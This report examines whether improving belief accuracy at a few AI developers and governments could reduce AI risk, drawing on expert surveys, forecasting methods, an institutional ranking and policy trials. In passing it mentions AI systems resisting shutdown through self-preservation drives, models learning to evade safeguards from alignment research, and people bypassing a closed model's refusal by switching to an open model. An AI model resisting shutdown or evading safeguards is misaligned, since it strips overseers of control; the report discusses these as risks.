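# Whether targeting influential institutions can improve collective epistemics around AI risk

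## What would it mean to improve collective epistemics about AI risk, and why start with a few institutions?

Collective epistemics means how well a group gathers evidence, forms beliefs from it, corrects its errors and uses those beliefs to make decisions. The group may be a whole society, a ministry, a company or a scientific field. People who work on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in this because they think AI could do severe harm, in extreme cases by escaping human control or causing human extinction, and because they suspect that many of those who could prevent this misjudge the danger. Some of them argue that it may be enough for a few AI developers, governments and expert communities to judge the risk more accurately, even if society as a whole does not.

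Definitions of collective epistemics differ in scope. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes it as humanity's shared capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well, along with a healthy information environment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on "epistemic infrastructure", the institutions and practices a society uses to establish facts, communicate decisions, resolve disagreements and coordinate its responses. Including decisions in the definition matters because a company whose engineers have measured a hazard correctly still has poor collective epistemics if the board never hears of it.

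### What people disagree about

Experts disagree about how likely severe harm is, when it might come and which safeguards would work. Their estimates of its likelihood span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who considers it effectively zero.

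Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on questions whose answers are now known) gave 70%. Fifty deaths is the scale of a bad industrial accident, so a person can consistently give 70% to such an event and well under 1% to extinction.

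Question wording and self-selection also make surveys of AI researchers harder to interpret. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers a large survey in which half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers invited, but he declined because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk view for granted. If many others declined for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than the invited researchers as a whole, but his refusal alone doesn't show how many did.

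Field's survey of 111 AI experts covered the other two disputes. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of his respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. On safeguards, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Safety researchers rejected that statement almost unanimously, averaging 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, while academics averaged 2.93. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that AI could reliably be turned off. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

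Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the theory of AI safety. Across the sample, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. People who already worry have more reason to read the literature, so the correlation would appear even if the literature were wrong. It therefore doesn't show that sceptics are unworried because they are uninformed, or that teaching them would change their minds. The sample also limits the finding, because only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. Those researchers knew somewhat less than their colleagues about the harder parts of ordinary machine learning.

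### Informing and persuading

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power concentration* (rosehadshar, 2026), a forum post, did not define "epistemic intervention", and one reader gave up on it for that reason. rosehadshar apologised and pointed to a set of designs for software tools. A wider definition is more useful here. An epistemic intervention is an effort to make a person's or group's beliefs more accurate or more responsive to evidence, whatever conclusion results. Advocacy is an effort to win support for a particular conclusion or policy. It may also make beliefs more accurate, if the conclusion is true and the arguments are sound, but the advocate would count winning support as a success even if it didn't.

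Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thirty years. She attends a vivid briefing, with a month-by-month story of how events might unfold, and leaves thinking the chance is 50%. Someone who wants stricter rules will be pleased, but the higher estimate alone doesn't show whether the official's judgement has improved.

The size of the jump gives a first clue. In terms of odds she has gone from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, permits that move only on evidence 99 times as likely to turn up if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The news that a safeguard had failed in testing might carry some of that weight. A well-told story by itself carries very little, since a good writer could have told it in either world. (It might still help her by setting out a route to disaster that she had never considered.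 In that case her 1% had been a guess, and a large revision could be reasonable.)

A better test is whether she would also lower her estimate. Suppose she learns a month later that the safeguard she heard about has withstood repeated attempts to break it. If she moves to 30%, or can explain why the result doesn't change her estimate, the briefing has helped her reason about the risk. If she just dismisses the result, the briefing has only given her a position to hold. Another test is whether an equally skilful briefing for the opposite conclusion would have moved her just as far. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), suggests comparing how well an AI system persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. The same comparison could be applied to human briefers.

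Anyone who briefs many officials can also check how often their estimates rise sharply. An official whose 1% estimate is well founded should expect evidence to raise it to 50% at most one time in fifty, because 0.01 divided by 0.50 is 0.02. If she expected this more often, her average estimate after seeing the evidence would be above 1%, so she should already have raised her estimate. If a programme moves nearly everyone from 1% to 50%, then either their starting estimates were badly founded or the presentation persuades people regardless of the facts.

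Measuring how much people's views change is much easier than measuring whether those views become more accurate. Field had his respondents rate nine statements about AI safety before and after reading a randomly assigned text. The texts included an essay by Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook; Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field picked for its vivid near-future scenario; and, as a baseline, a magazine article that left out existential risk. Random assignment makes this a sound way to compare how persuasive the texts are. The experiment cannot show which text made its readers more accurate, because nobody knows whether statements such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" are true.

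### Keeping score

Forecasters have good tools for judging predictions when the outcomes can be checked. One is calibration, the match between the probabilities someone states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about eight in ten of them happen.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, measures accuracy more fully. For a single yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The overall score is the average across all the questions, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

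Suppose eight of ten questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 80% every time gets an average score of 0.16. Saying 99% every time gives 0.196, because each of the two misses adds almost a full point to the total, and saying 50% gives 0.25. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q can expect a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

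Well-calibrated forecasts are not always useful. If half of a set of events occur, a forecaster who gives each of them a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, but the forecasts don't show which events are more likely. A colleague who gives 90% to the events that occur and 10% to the rest gets a better score of 0.01, even though she is slightly miscalibrated (her "90%" events happen every time). An official needs forecasts that are well calibrated and that also distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

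### When the answer comes too late

None of this works directly for catastrophe. If thirty years pass without one, the official's old estimate of 1% gets a score of 0.0001 and her new estimate of 50% gets 0.25. If the catastrophe happens, the scores are 0.9801 and 0.25, but they come too late to be useful. Either way, a single result is little evidence of calibration. Someone who estimated 1% and someone who estimated 10% would both expect thirty years without a catastrophe. And if a high estimate leads a government to take precautions that work, the person who gave it gets a bad score.

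Researchers therefore use stand-ins, the most straightforward of which is to ask questions whose answers will soon be known. Finnveden, who is thinking mainly of AI forecasting systems, would use questions with a horizon of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument lead to accurate forecasts, and then rely on those kinds of argument for longer-term questions. The weakness of this approach is that a person may be very good at predicting next spring's regulations or test results but have no particular skill at predicting an unprecedented event.

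Another proxy is how well forecasters predict one another's estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants gave their own estimates and also guessed what superforecasters and subject experts would say. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the fifth who guessed others' views best put the chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the fifth who guessed worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. One reading is that people who understand their opponents' arguments worry less, and that their lower estimates deserve more trust. Another is that people tend to assume others think as they do, so those whose views are close to the average will guess it well whether or not it is right.

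Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching what another group concludes about the same question. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews two studies of it from 2021. In one, the experimenters randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, a proper score based on real outcomes, or no scoring. Reciprocal scoring produced clearly more accurate answers than no scoring. Its answers were slightly less accurate than those under the proper score, but the difference was not significant, and people spent as much time and consulted as many sources under both. This is encouraging, although the set-up differed somewhat from the method its inventors described. The other study applied the method to a question with no observable outcome, so it could demonstrate the procedure but not test its accuracy. A deeper problem is that groups with the same blind spot will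 agree with each other and be rewarded for it.

Researchers can also grade the reasoning behind forecasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a language model to check a forecaster's written explanation for 60 patterns, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points according to how clearly it appears. Its example question, whether the six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, has a known answer, so researchers can check which patterns correlate with accurate forecasts. For questions about catastrophe, they would have to assume that the same patterns correlate with accuracy.

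An evaluator could put the official through all four exercises. Good results would be a reason to take her 50% estimate more seriously, and poor results would be a reason to doubt it, but neither would establish the right number.

### Where the idea of targeting came from

The interest in particular groups grew out of a worry about persuasion. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considered software that helps people change minds by analysing an audience, selecting what it reads, conversing with it or coaching a human persuader. He expected both the tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, with a moderate decline in "collective epistemology" as the net result. Society would become somewhat worse at noticing and solving problems, including those of AI safety. The decline could also happen locally, within his own community or the communities it hoped to influence, and he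 thought that would be "almost as bad". His main concern was the point at which it becomes too late to reduce the risk. Worse judgement brings that point closer, and it may come well before any AI takes control.

Kokotajlo did not recommend a programme. He doubted that anyone could do much to prevent the decline, noted that many people were already warning about recommendation algorithms, and gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). His claim also doesn't imply that a local improvement would be almost as good as a general one, because a bad decision at one company may be enough to cause a disaster, while preventing one usually takes more than a good decision at a single company.

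Finnveden makes a more hopeful argument. He thinks most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors", because hardly any powerful people want AI to take over but many of them underestimate the chance that it will. His own probability of takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about this. He sees AI companies and governments as the key actors, partly because he especially wants their decisions to be well informed and partly because they will have the best access to advanced AI, which could help them think. He would like opposition parties to get such help at about the same time, so that each can check the others.

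This large claim rests on two assumptions that a critic could reject. One is that the true risk is higher than most powerful people believe. Someone who puts it near zero would expect better calibration to make alarmed officials relax, with little effect on safety. The other is that people who see the danger will act on it. Finnveden adds in a note that he also fears races between states whose leaders see the gap between winning and losing as comparable to the gap between losing and an AI takeover. He is moderately optimistic that such a race would stop if everyone involved put the chance of takeover at 20% or more. His estimate of a halving applies to a world in which people in general judge the risk well, and he gives no figure for one in which only three companies and two governments do.

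A forum post from April 2026 makes the case for narrow targeting more directly, although it is about the danger of a few people seizing power rather than AI doing so. Its author, rosehadshar, grants that some tools for better thinking only work well when nearly everyone uses them. For example, software that traces where a claim came from is most valuable when society widely trusts it. Other tools need only a few important users, such as journalists with automated help in searching public records, "influential elites" with automated forecasts, or a handful of decision-makers with software that prompts them to reflect before they act. Such tools can exist without new laws. rosehadshar concedes that getting people to adopt them is hard, but this is easier when only a few people need to.

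The author wrote the note in half an hour and says in a footnote that it gives only the favourable case, expecting others to argue the opposite. Much of it depends on the broad route, because its central idea is that a public that understands its own interests will not give anyone too much power. Better forecasts for elites could even help an elite that wants more power, a risk the author acknowledges. On that point, the argument applies quite well to AI takeover. Would-be autocrats gain from seizing power, but almost nobody gains from losing control to a machine, so there is less reason to fear what powerful people would do with a clearer view of the danger.

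A short list of institutions is appealing partly because the broad alternative looks so daunting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a slow erosion of shared knowledge in which AI-generated material outgrows people's capacity to check it and AI systems displace human authorities, all through many small decisions that each seem reasonable. A problem with so many contributors has no obvious starting point. Still, even those most interested in the choice between broad and narrow efforts haven't settled it. Forethought, the research organisation that published Finnveden's essay, sets out hopes and fears for the whole field in *The good, the bad and the ugly*, but leaves for later work the question of when good outcomes require everyone to think better and when they require it only of those who already think most clearly.

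### Four steps from a briefing to a safer world

An intervention of this kind reduces risk only if it reaches the people it is meant for (contact), their beliefs become more accurate, they then decide something differently, and the new decision leads to a safer outcome. Each step should be compared with what would have happened without the intervention. The difference is the counterfactual effect, which is zero if an official was about to read the same evidence in the newspaper.

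Each step can fail even if the others succeed. The briefing may go to an assistant who never passes it on. The official may attend and leave with a less accurate estimate of the risk than she had before. She may judge the risk well but find that her minister has other priorities, or decide that she would rather run the risk than fall behind a rival. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) is relevant to this third step. Most of the national security experts it surveyed saw the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe as at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers, who understand how such decisions are made, though many no longer make them. Finally, the official may get her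 way, and her country may adopt a safeguard that does not work or that a developer elsewhere ignores.

All four steps have to succeed, so the odds shrink quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a programme has an 80% chance of reaching the right person, that contact improves that person's beliefs 50% of the time, that better beliefs change a decision 30% of the time, and that a changed decision makes the outcome safer 20% of the time. The overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 2.4%. The programme may still be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough and the briefing costs little. But a programme that reports only how many officials it has met provides evidence only about the first step.

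Choosing a few institutions makes contact easier and leaves more time for each person, which may help with accuracy. It improves the chances at the third and fourth steps only if the people chosen make the decisions that matter. For AI, the obvious candidates are the governments of a few powerful countries and the frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general models).

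## Are the decisions that matter concentrated in a few institutions?

The most systematic attempt to answer this question is a March 2022 landscape analysis by the Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve decision-making at powerful organisations. The analysis identified the institutions that offered the best opportunities to improve the world over the next 10 to 100 years. Organisations that build or govern AI took most of the top places, even though the analysis was not specifically about AI.

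### How the project drew up its list

The project began with 1,207 candidates, mostly from existing lists of large companies, foundations, universities and employers. The team also counted which institutions' members sat most often on 55 global commissions, and asked 92 experts to name the world's most powerful institutions; 30 replied. The team used these sources and some editorial judgement to make a short list of 77. Researchers then wrote profiles of three to five pages on 41 of them, and the team built a model with more than 1,700 variables to compare those 41. The work took 250 to 300 hours, or six to seven hours for each profiled institution.

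For each institution, the team estimated how much a hypothetical, well-designed $100 million effort would add to human wellbeing over ten years and how much it would reduce existential risk over a hundred. The top ten for existential risk were five technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI), three American public bodies (the Executive Office of the President, the National Security Council and Congress), the European Union, and the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party. Seven of these were also in the top ten for wellbeing, along with Google, China's State Council and the World Health Organization.

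The project assumed an 8% chance that civilisation would suffer an unrecoverable disaster in the next century. It estimated that efforts at all 41 institutions could reduce that chance by up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15% of the risk. The top ten institutions accounted for over 70% of the reduction, compared with 24% if all 41 had mattered equally. That 70% share is 0.84 percentage points, or about a tenth of the total risk.

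The ten institutions named also amount to fewer than ten separate targets, because DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and the National Security Council is part of the Executive Office of the President. The team tried to avoid double-counting influence by crediting a parent body only with its direct power over the smaller one, such as the power to choose its leader.

### A product of three guesses

The model follows a framework that the Effective Institutions Project had published in August 2021. In simplified form, the benefit of working on an institution is:

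stakes × chance of change × counterfactual share

The stakes are how much existential risk depends on what the institution does. The chance of change is the fraction of that risk we could expect a serious effort to remove. The counterfactual share is the part of the improvement that other reformers would not have achieved anyway.

The framework includes a worked example for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety. At the top of the project's ranges, pandemics carry a 3% existential risk over the century and the FDA could influence 5% of it, which gives 0.15 percentage points. Food-system collapse adds 0.005 points and all other risks add 0.016, for a total of 0.171. The project guessed that reform could remove 60% of this and that half of the improvement would happen anyway, so reform would reduce existential risk by 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5,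 or about 0.05 points. The project considered a reduction of 0.0001 to 0.001 points more likely. But its "more plausible" figure for the existential risk the FDA could influence, 1 in 10,000, gives 0.003 points in the same calculation.

A reader who examined the 2022 model reported that, for the Executive Office of the President, it had a 50% reduction in the risk from that office, 40% of which would have happened anyway, and a final benefit of 0.135 points. These figures imply stakes of 0.45 points, since 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.135. The last two factors multiply to 0.3, the same product as for the FDA. On these figures, the White House is as easy to improve as the FDA, and the difference in benefit comes entirely from the stakes.

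Nobody measured any of these inputs. The 8% came from the project's "eyeball synthesis" of published estimates in a database compiled by the researcher Michael Aird. Its estimates for AI were much higher than those for other dangers, which is why AI organisations dominate the list. The team acknowledged that the ranking would be affected if the database had oversampled pessimists. When the team had no specific information about the chance of changing an institution, it assumed that the institution would be harder to influence if it was large, bureaucratic or socially distant from effective altruism, the movement to which several of the project's funders and advisers belong. Of the 41 profiles, 24 rested on desk research by people with no special knowledge of the institution. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author, an outside reviewer or both, but none met the project's top standard, which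 was review by several outside experts.

Institutional reform projects in developing countries provide one rough outside check on the chance of change. SDG Action's *Building effective institutions* cites Matt Andrews's finding that these projects had only a 50-50 chance of producing better institutions. An effort to improve the White House would be very different. But if it also succeeded half the time, it would cut the expected risk that depends on the office by 50% only if every success removed all of that risk.

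The project acknowledged most of this, describing its headline figures as "extremely rough" and closer to an upper bound than a forecast. It said it had worked harder on the ranking than on the absolute numbers. The estimates leave out accidental harm from a badly run campaign. At $100 million each, ten institutions would cost $1 billion, and the reader who had examined the model thought it "quite optimistic" that this could reduce existential risk by about one percentage point.

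Another reader questioned the finding of concentration itself, because the model compared institutions that experts had named mostly for their perceived power. A campaign to change the advice that university careers services give could do more good than one aimed at the White House, but the method could not detect this. Ian David Moss, the lead author, replied that he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below 55% with all 77 institutions included. He also granted that concentration among institutions doesn't show that targeting them gives the best value for money, and he called his overall confidence in the claim "moderately low". The project team planned a second, more robust edition for the winter of 2022–23, but none appears among his forum posts.

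The figure of a tenth also covers much more than epistemic interventions. The project counted an institution as improved if it made more accurate judgements, adopted more altruistic aims, gave more attention to its most important decisions or considered a wider range of options. The benefit from accuracy alone must therefore be smaller, and it could be negative at an institution with bad aims.

### The list in late 2026

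The 2022 top ten still matches the leading American developers fairly well, with one large omission, Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is the leading public model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 65 points. OpenAI, Google and Meta are also ahead of the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 47. OpenAI, Meta and Google's DeepMind were all in the 2022 top ten, but the analysis mentioned Anthropic only as a new company that former OpenAI safety researchers had founded. A funder who had followed the list strictly would have ignored the company that now leads the index.

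The list also contained no Chinese developer. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* covers a September 2026 review in which the research firm RedMonk found that nearly all of the largest and strongest open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) came from China. The few exceptions included models from the American companies Nvidia and Thinking Machines. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models rose from 4.5% of business use at the start of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. Its customers can switch models easily, so the share across all businesses may be lower.

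Most of the public bodies with legal power over these companies were on the list. Congress can pass laws that bind every American developer, and the President directs the agencies that apply them. The European Union was already drafting rules for general-purpose AI in 2022. These became part of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, which applies to any company that offers such models in Europe, wherever it is based. The project identified the State Council as China's chief AI regulator and the Politburo as the body that would take over in a crisis.

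The US Department of Commerce was not among the 13 institutions that reached either top ten. The department controls exports of advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that it has tightened its rules on how data centres elsewhere in Asia rent processing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases as a result. The department therefore has some power over companies that are not directly subject to American law, and someone drawing up the list today would probably put it near the top.

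After only four and a half years, the list clearly lacked two important bodies and a whole group of developers, although the project was estimating effects over a century. It did warn that young technology companies could lose their importance within that time. Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, a charity evaluator's case for funding the project, argues that better algorithms, cheaper computing and leaked models are also increasing the number of institutions that could matter.

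### How long the leaders can decide alone

A handful of companies can keep a dangerous capability from spreading only until someone else builds it. The gap between closed and open-weight models is a good measure of how long that might take, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them or stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models took to match scores that proprietary models had already reached. The latest figure, for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026, was 93 days, or about three months. Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

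Other estimates are longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking and other cyber skills. Tom's Hardware suggests that the general gap could reach nine months, partly because of the chip rules and partly because American companies are making distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. The estimates also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring the whole history of the gap with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed.

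If every closed developer agreed that a capability was too dangerous to release, their agreement might therefore keep it from the public for three to nine months. The delay could be longer if the open-weight developers had been relying on distillation, because they would have no released model to copy. Three to nine months is long enough to patch vulnerable software or warn a government, but probably not to solve a hard research problem.

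Refusals by the companies' models have already proved easy to get round. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, its staff asked closed models for help, but safeguards blocked the request, so they used GLM, an open model, instead. An attacker could have made the same switch.

### Why powerful institutions are hard to change

An institution that makes important decisions attracts everyone who wants to influence them. In late July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. @IT reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, soon published a letter opposing restrictions on open models, and by the end of that week 235 companies had signed it, including Microsoft, IBM and Dell. Officials who attend a briefing on AI risk will also hear from these companies, which can meet with them every week.

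Moss thought the difficulty was easy to exaggerate. He noted that he shared seven LinkedIn connections with the President's chief of staff and that the wider community of reformers had many more. Such connections make contact easier, but we can infer little from them about the steps after contact.

Some of the project's own profiles describe further obstacles. Meta's employees had organised to change the company and taken their complaints to the press, but its leaders mostly tolerated the pressure as a normal part of business. Each new President can easily change the White House's priorities. OpenAI scored well partly because it was small, with about 250 employees, and had altruistic roots that might make it more open to feedback. But by 2026, according to RedMonk, OpenAI and Anthropic needed to keep growing to justify valuations close to a trillion dollars.

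The best counterargument is that even powerful institutions are often short of people who understand AI. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes expertise and staffing in key institutions, especially government bodies, as "uncomfortably scarce". GovAI supplies research and trained people to such bodies, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible. An official with no technical staff may welcome help that a well-staffed company would ignore. A powerful institution can therefore be quite easy to help on a technical question that nobody else has explained, even if it is hard to reach on questions where companies have strong interests.

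It may also be better to start with a less influential institution. One critic of the 2022 analysis pointed out that campaigners against battery cages had won over companies before approaching lawmakers. A city, a state or a receptive smaller country could similarly test an AI rule first. Moss replied that such a trial should be budgeted as part of a longer campaign aimed at the larger institution. This is reasonable, but it means the top-ranked institution need not be the first one campaigners approach.

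Even a few institutions can make a great many decisions. Watney, in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, expects good outcomes from AI to depend on institutions repeatedly revising their choices as the facts change. In his example from AI safety, the consensus two or three years ago favoured including alignment research in the text models first learn from, so that they would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that this research should be left out, because it can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A campaigner who had persuaded every developer to follow the earlier consensus would now have to persuade them to reverse it. On Watney's view, it is more useful to make an institution better at noticing its mistakes than to persuade it once.

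### When the least careful developer decides the outcome

Multiplying stakes by the chance of change treats each institution separately, which can mislead when any one of them could cause a disaster alone. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the least careful actor determines the outcome, so improving the others helps little.

Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of a reckless release, meaning the release of a model whose dangers the developer has badly misjudged. The chance of at least one reckless release is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table shows the results of improving some or all of the developers.

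| Developers' individual chances | Chance of at least one reckless release |
|---|---|
| All five at 10% | 41% |
| One at 2%, four at 10% | 36% |
| Four at 2%, one at 10% | 17% |
| All five at 2% | 10% |
| Five at 2%, plus a sixth at 10% | 19% |

Improving one developer lowers the total risk by only five percentage points. Even if it became perfectly safe, the total would still be 34%. If all five improve, the total falls to 10%, but a sixth developer that nobody has reached would almost double it. Open-weight developers are a few months behind the leaders, so a sixth is quite likely to appear.

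These figures assume that the developers' mistakes are independent, so a reckless release by one doesn't change the chance of a reckless release by another. Real developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar safety tests, so they may all miss the same hazard. In the extreme case, where all five err together or not at all, the initial risk is 10% rather than 41%. Improving one developer then achieves nothing, because the other four still make the mistake, while improving all five cuts the risk to 2%. Competition can also link developers' decisions, because a company that sees a rival release a model early may cut its own testing short, and a company that sees a rival wait may feel able to wait too. When competition links decisions this way, improving one developer could do more good than the table suggests.

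### When one actor is enough

If a government with power over all five developers required tests that cut each company's chance from 10% to 2%, the total would fall from 41% to 10%, a reduction of 31 points. Certain success with one developer would reduce it by only five points. A campaign with a one-in-six chance of persuading that government would therefore be worth about as much as one certain to transform a single company.

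A single well-informed company can also be enough if it shares what it learns. If one developer discovers that a common safety test misses a dangerous behaviour and publishes the finding, rivals that read it and correct the test can protect their own customers too.

The Commerce Department's chip rules come closest to a real case of one government body affecting many developers at once. They reach companies outside American jurisdiction because those companies want Nvidia's chips. But this power is partial and may not last, since DeepSeek is already moving its software to Huawei chips. The rules also slow Chinese developers down without making them test their models more carefully, so they show that a single department can impose a delay, but not that it can impose a safety requirement like the one in the example.

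No government has full power over every developer. If three of the five companies were American and two Chinese, an American testing rule that bound only the American companies would reduce the total risk from 41% to 24%. Reducing it further to 10% would require a similar rule in China. The Effective Institutions Project saw only an "extremely narrow" route to influence there, through the state-run think tanks and academics who advise the Politburo, and thought Chinese citizens and organisations were best placed to use it.

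## Has giving decision-makers better evidence worked in other fields?

Several research teams have tested whether officials change their minds or policies when given evidence. Most ran randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the evidence, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the evidence rather than to the kind of official who seeks it. None of these trials concerned AI risk, and most concerned small matters such as the wording of a tax reminder. They are still the best guide to the middle of the causal chain, where contact has to improve officials' beliefs and those beliefs have to change their decisions.

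### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments that covered 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the experiment on beliefs, 764 officials at municipal conferences, nearly half of them mayors, predicted how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores in their own town. To learn what a real trial of such a programme had found, they were willing to give up, on average, about $36 worth of tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States.

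Officials who saw a result moved roughly a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's. They gave more weight to large studies than to small ones, though probably by less than statistical theory would justify, and no more weight to studies from poorer countries than to American ones. About a quarter did not change their estimates. A test for confirmation bias (giving more weight to results that support one's existing view) found none. But the experiment measured these changes within minutes, so it can't show whether they lasted.

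The other experiment, which was about policy, involved 1,818 mayors at a national convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors. The team invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters. A local instructor presented trials in which such letters had raised tax compliance, showed a template and handed out a short brief. Of the invited mayors, 38% attended. Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned each municipality 15 to 24 months later to ask whether it sent reminders.

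In the control group, 32% did. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 21 points. This estimate applies to mayors who came because they were invited. The average effect across all invited mayors, including the majority who did not attend, is about four points.

The session also changed officials' beliefs. It had given 12% as the main estimate of how much the letters raise compliance, and more than a year later officials from municipalities whose mayor had attended gave answers about 20% closer to that figure. This held for tax staff who had not attended, so the information had evidently spread. But closeness to 12% is a slightly odd measure of accuracy, because nobody knows the true effect in each town and an official could do well by remembering the number from the handout.

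Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked equally well. The session may also have reminded mayors that unpaid taxes were a problem, although it did not lead them to adopt financial incentives for prompt payment, another common remedy. The trial covers contact, belief and decision, but the team could not observe whether more people paid their taxes, and relied on the earlier studies of reminder letters for that outcome.

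### Matching researchers with congressional offices

*Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a trial in the US Congress of something closer to a working relationship between researchers and congressional offices. The trial randomised 96 offices and, separately, 226 researchers. For each treatment office, staff with legislative experience asked what the office needed to know about child and family policy, assembled a team of suitable researchers and arranged meetings. The other offices received publicly available research materials.

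The main result, published in 2021, is that 23% more of the supported offices introduced at least one child and family bill containing research language. Penn State, where the project was based, describes this as more bills referencing research, but the trial counted offices, not bills. Research language included calls for new research as well as citations of studies and statistical results, so a bill whose only research language was a call for a study would count.

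The wording also doesn't make clear whether 23% is a gap in percentage points or a relative increase. Across both groups, 65% of offices introduced such a bill. If the groups were about equal in size, a gap of 23 percentage points would mean roughly 77% against 54%, while a relative increase of 23% would mean about 72% against 58%. Crowley and Scott later called the difference statistically significant in *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Issues in Science and Technology). They probably meant percentage points, because with fewer than 50 offices in each group, the 14-point gap implied by a relative increase could easily be chance. Even then, the size of the gap is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 4 to 43 points.

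The survey results were mostly null. Supported offices did not value research more as a direct basis for policy (p = 0.77) or as a way to justify or oppose existing proposals (p = 0.36). They valued it 7% more as a way to understand issues (p = 0.04), but one result at that level out of three tests is weak evidence. They were no more likely than the other offices to introduce a child and family bill of any kind, but the programme had not aimed to change that.

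Nobody measured whether the bills were better. Crowley and Scott note that, in a review of behavioural health legislation, bills that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. But an experienced sponsor with a large staff is more likely both to cite evidence and to get a bill passed, so the citations may have had no effect.

A related trial shows how misleading such measures can be, since a legislator can use more research language without understanding the subject any better. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), researchers emailed fact sheets to state legislators on health committees, and to their staff, during the COVID-19 pandemic. These legislators published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that used research language than the control group did, but 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge.

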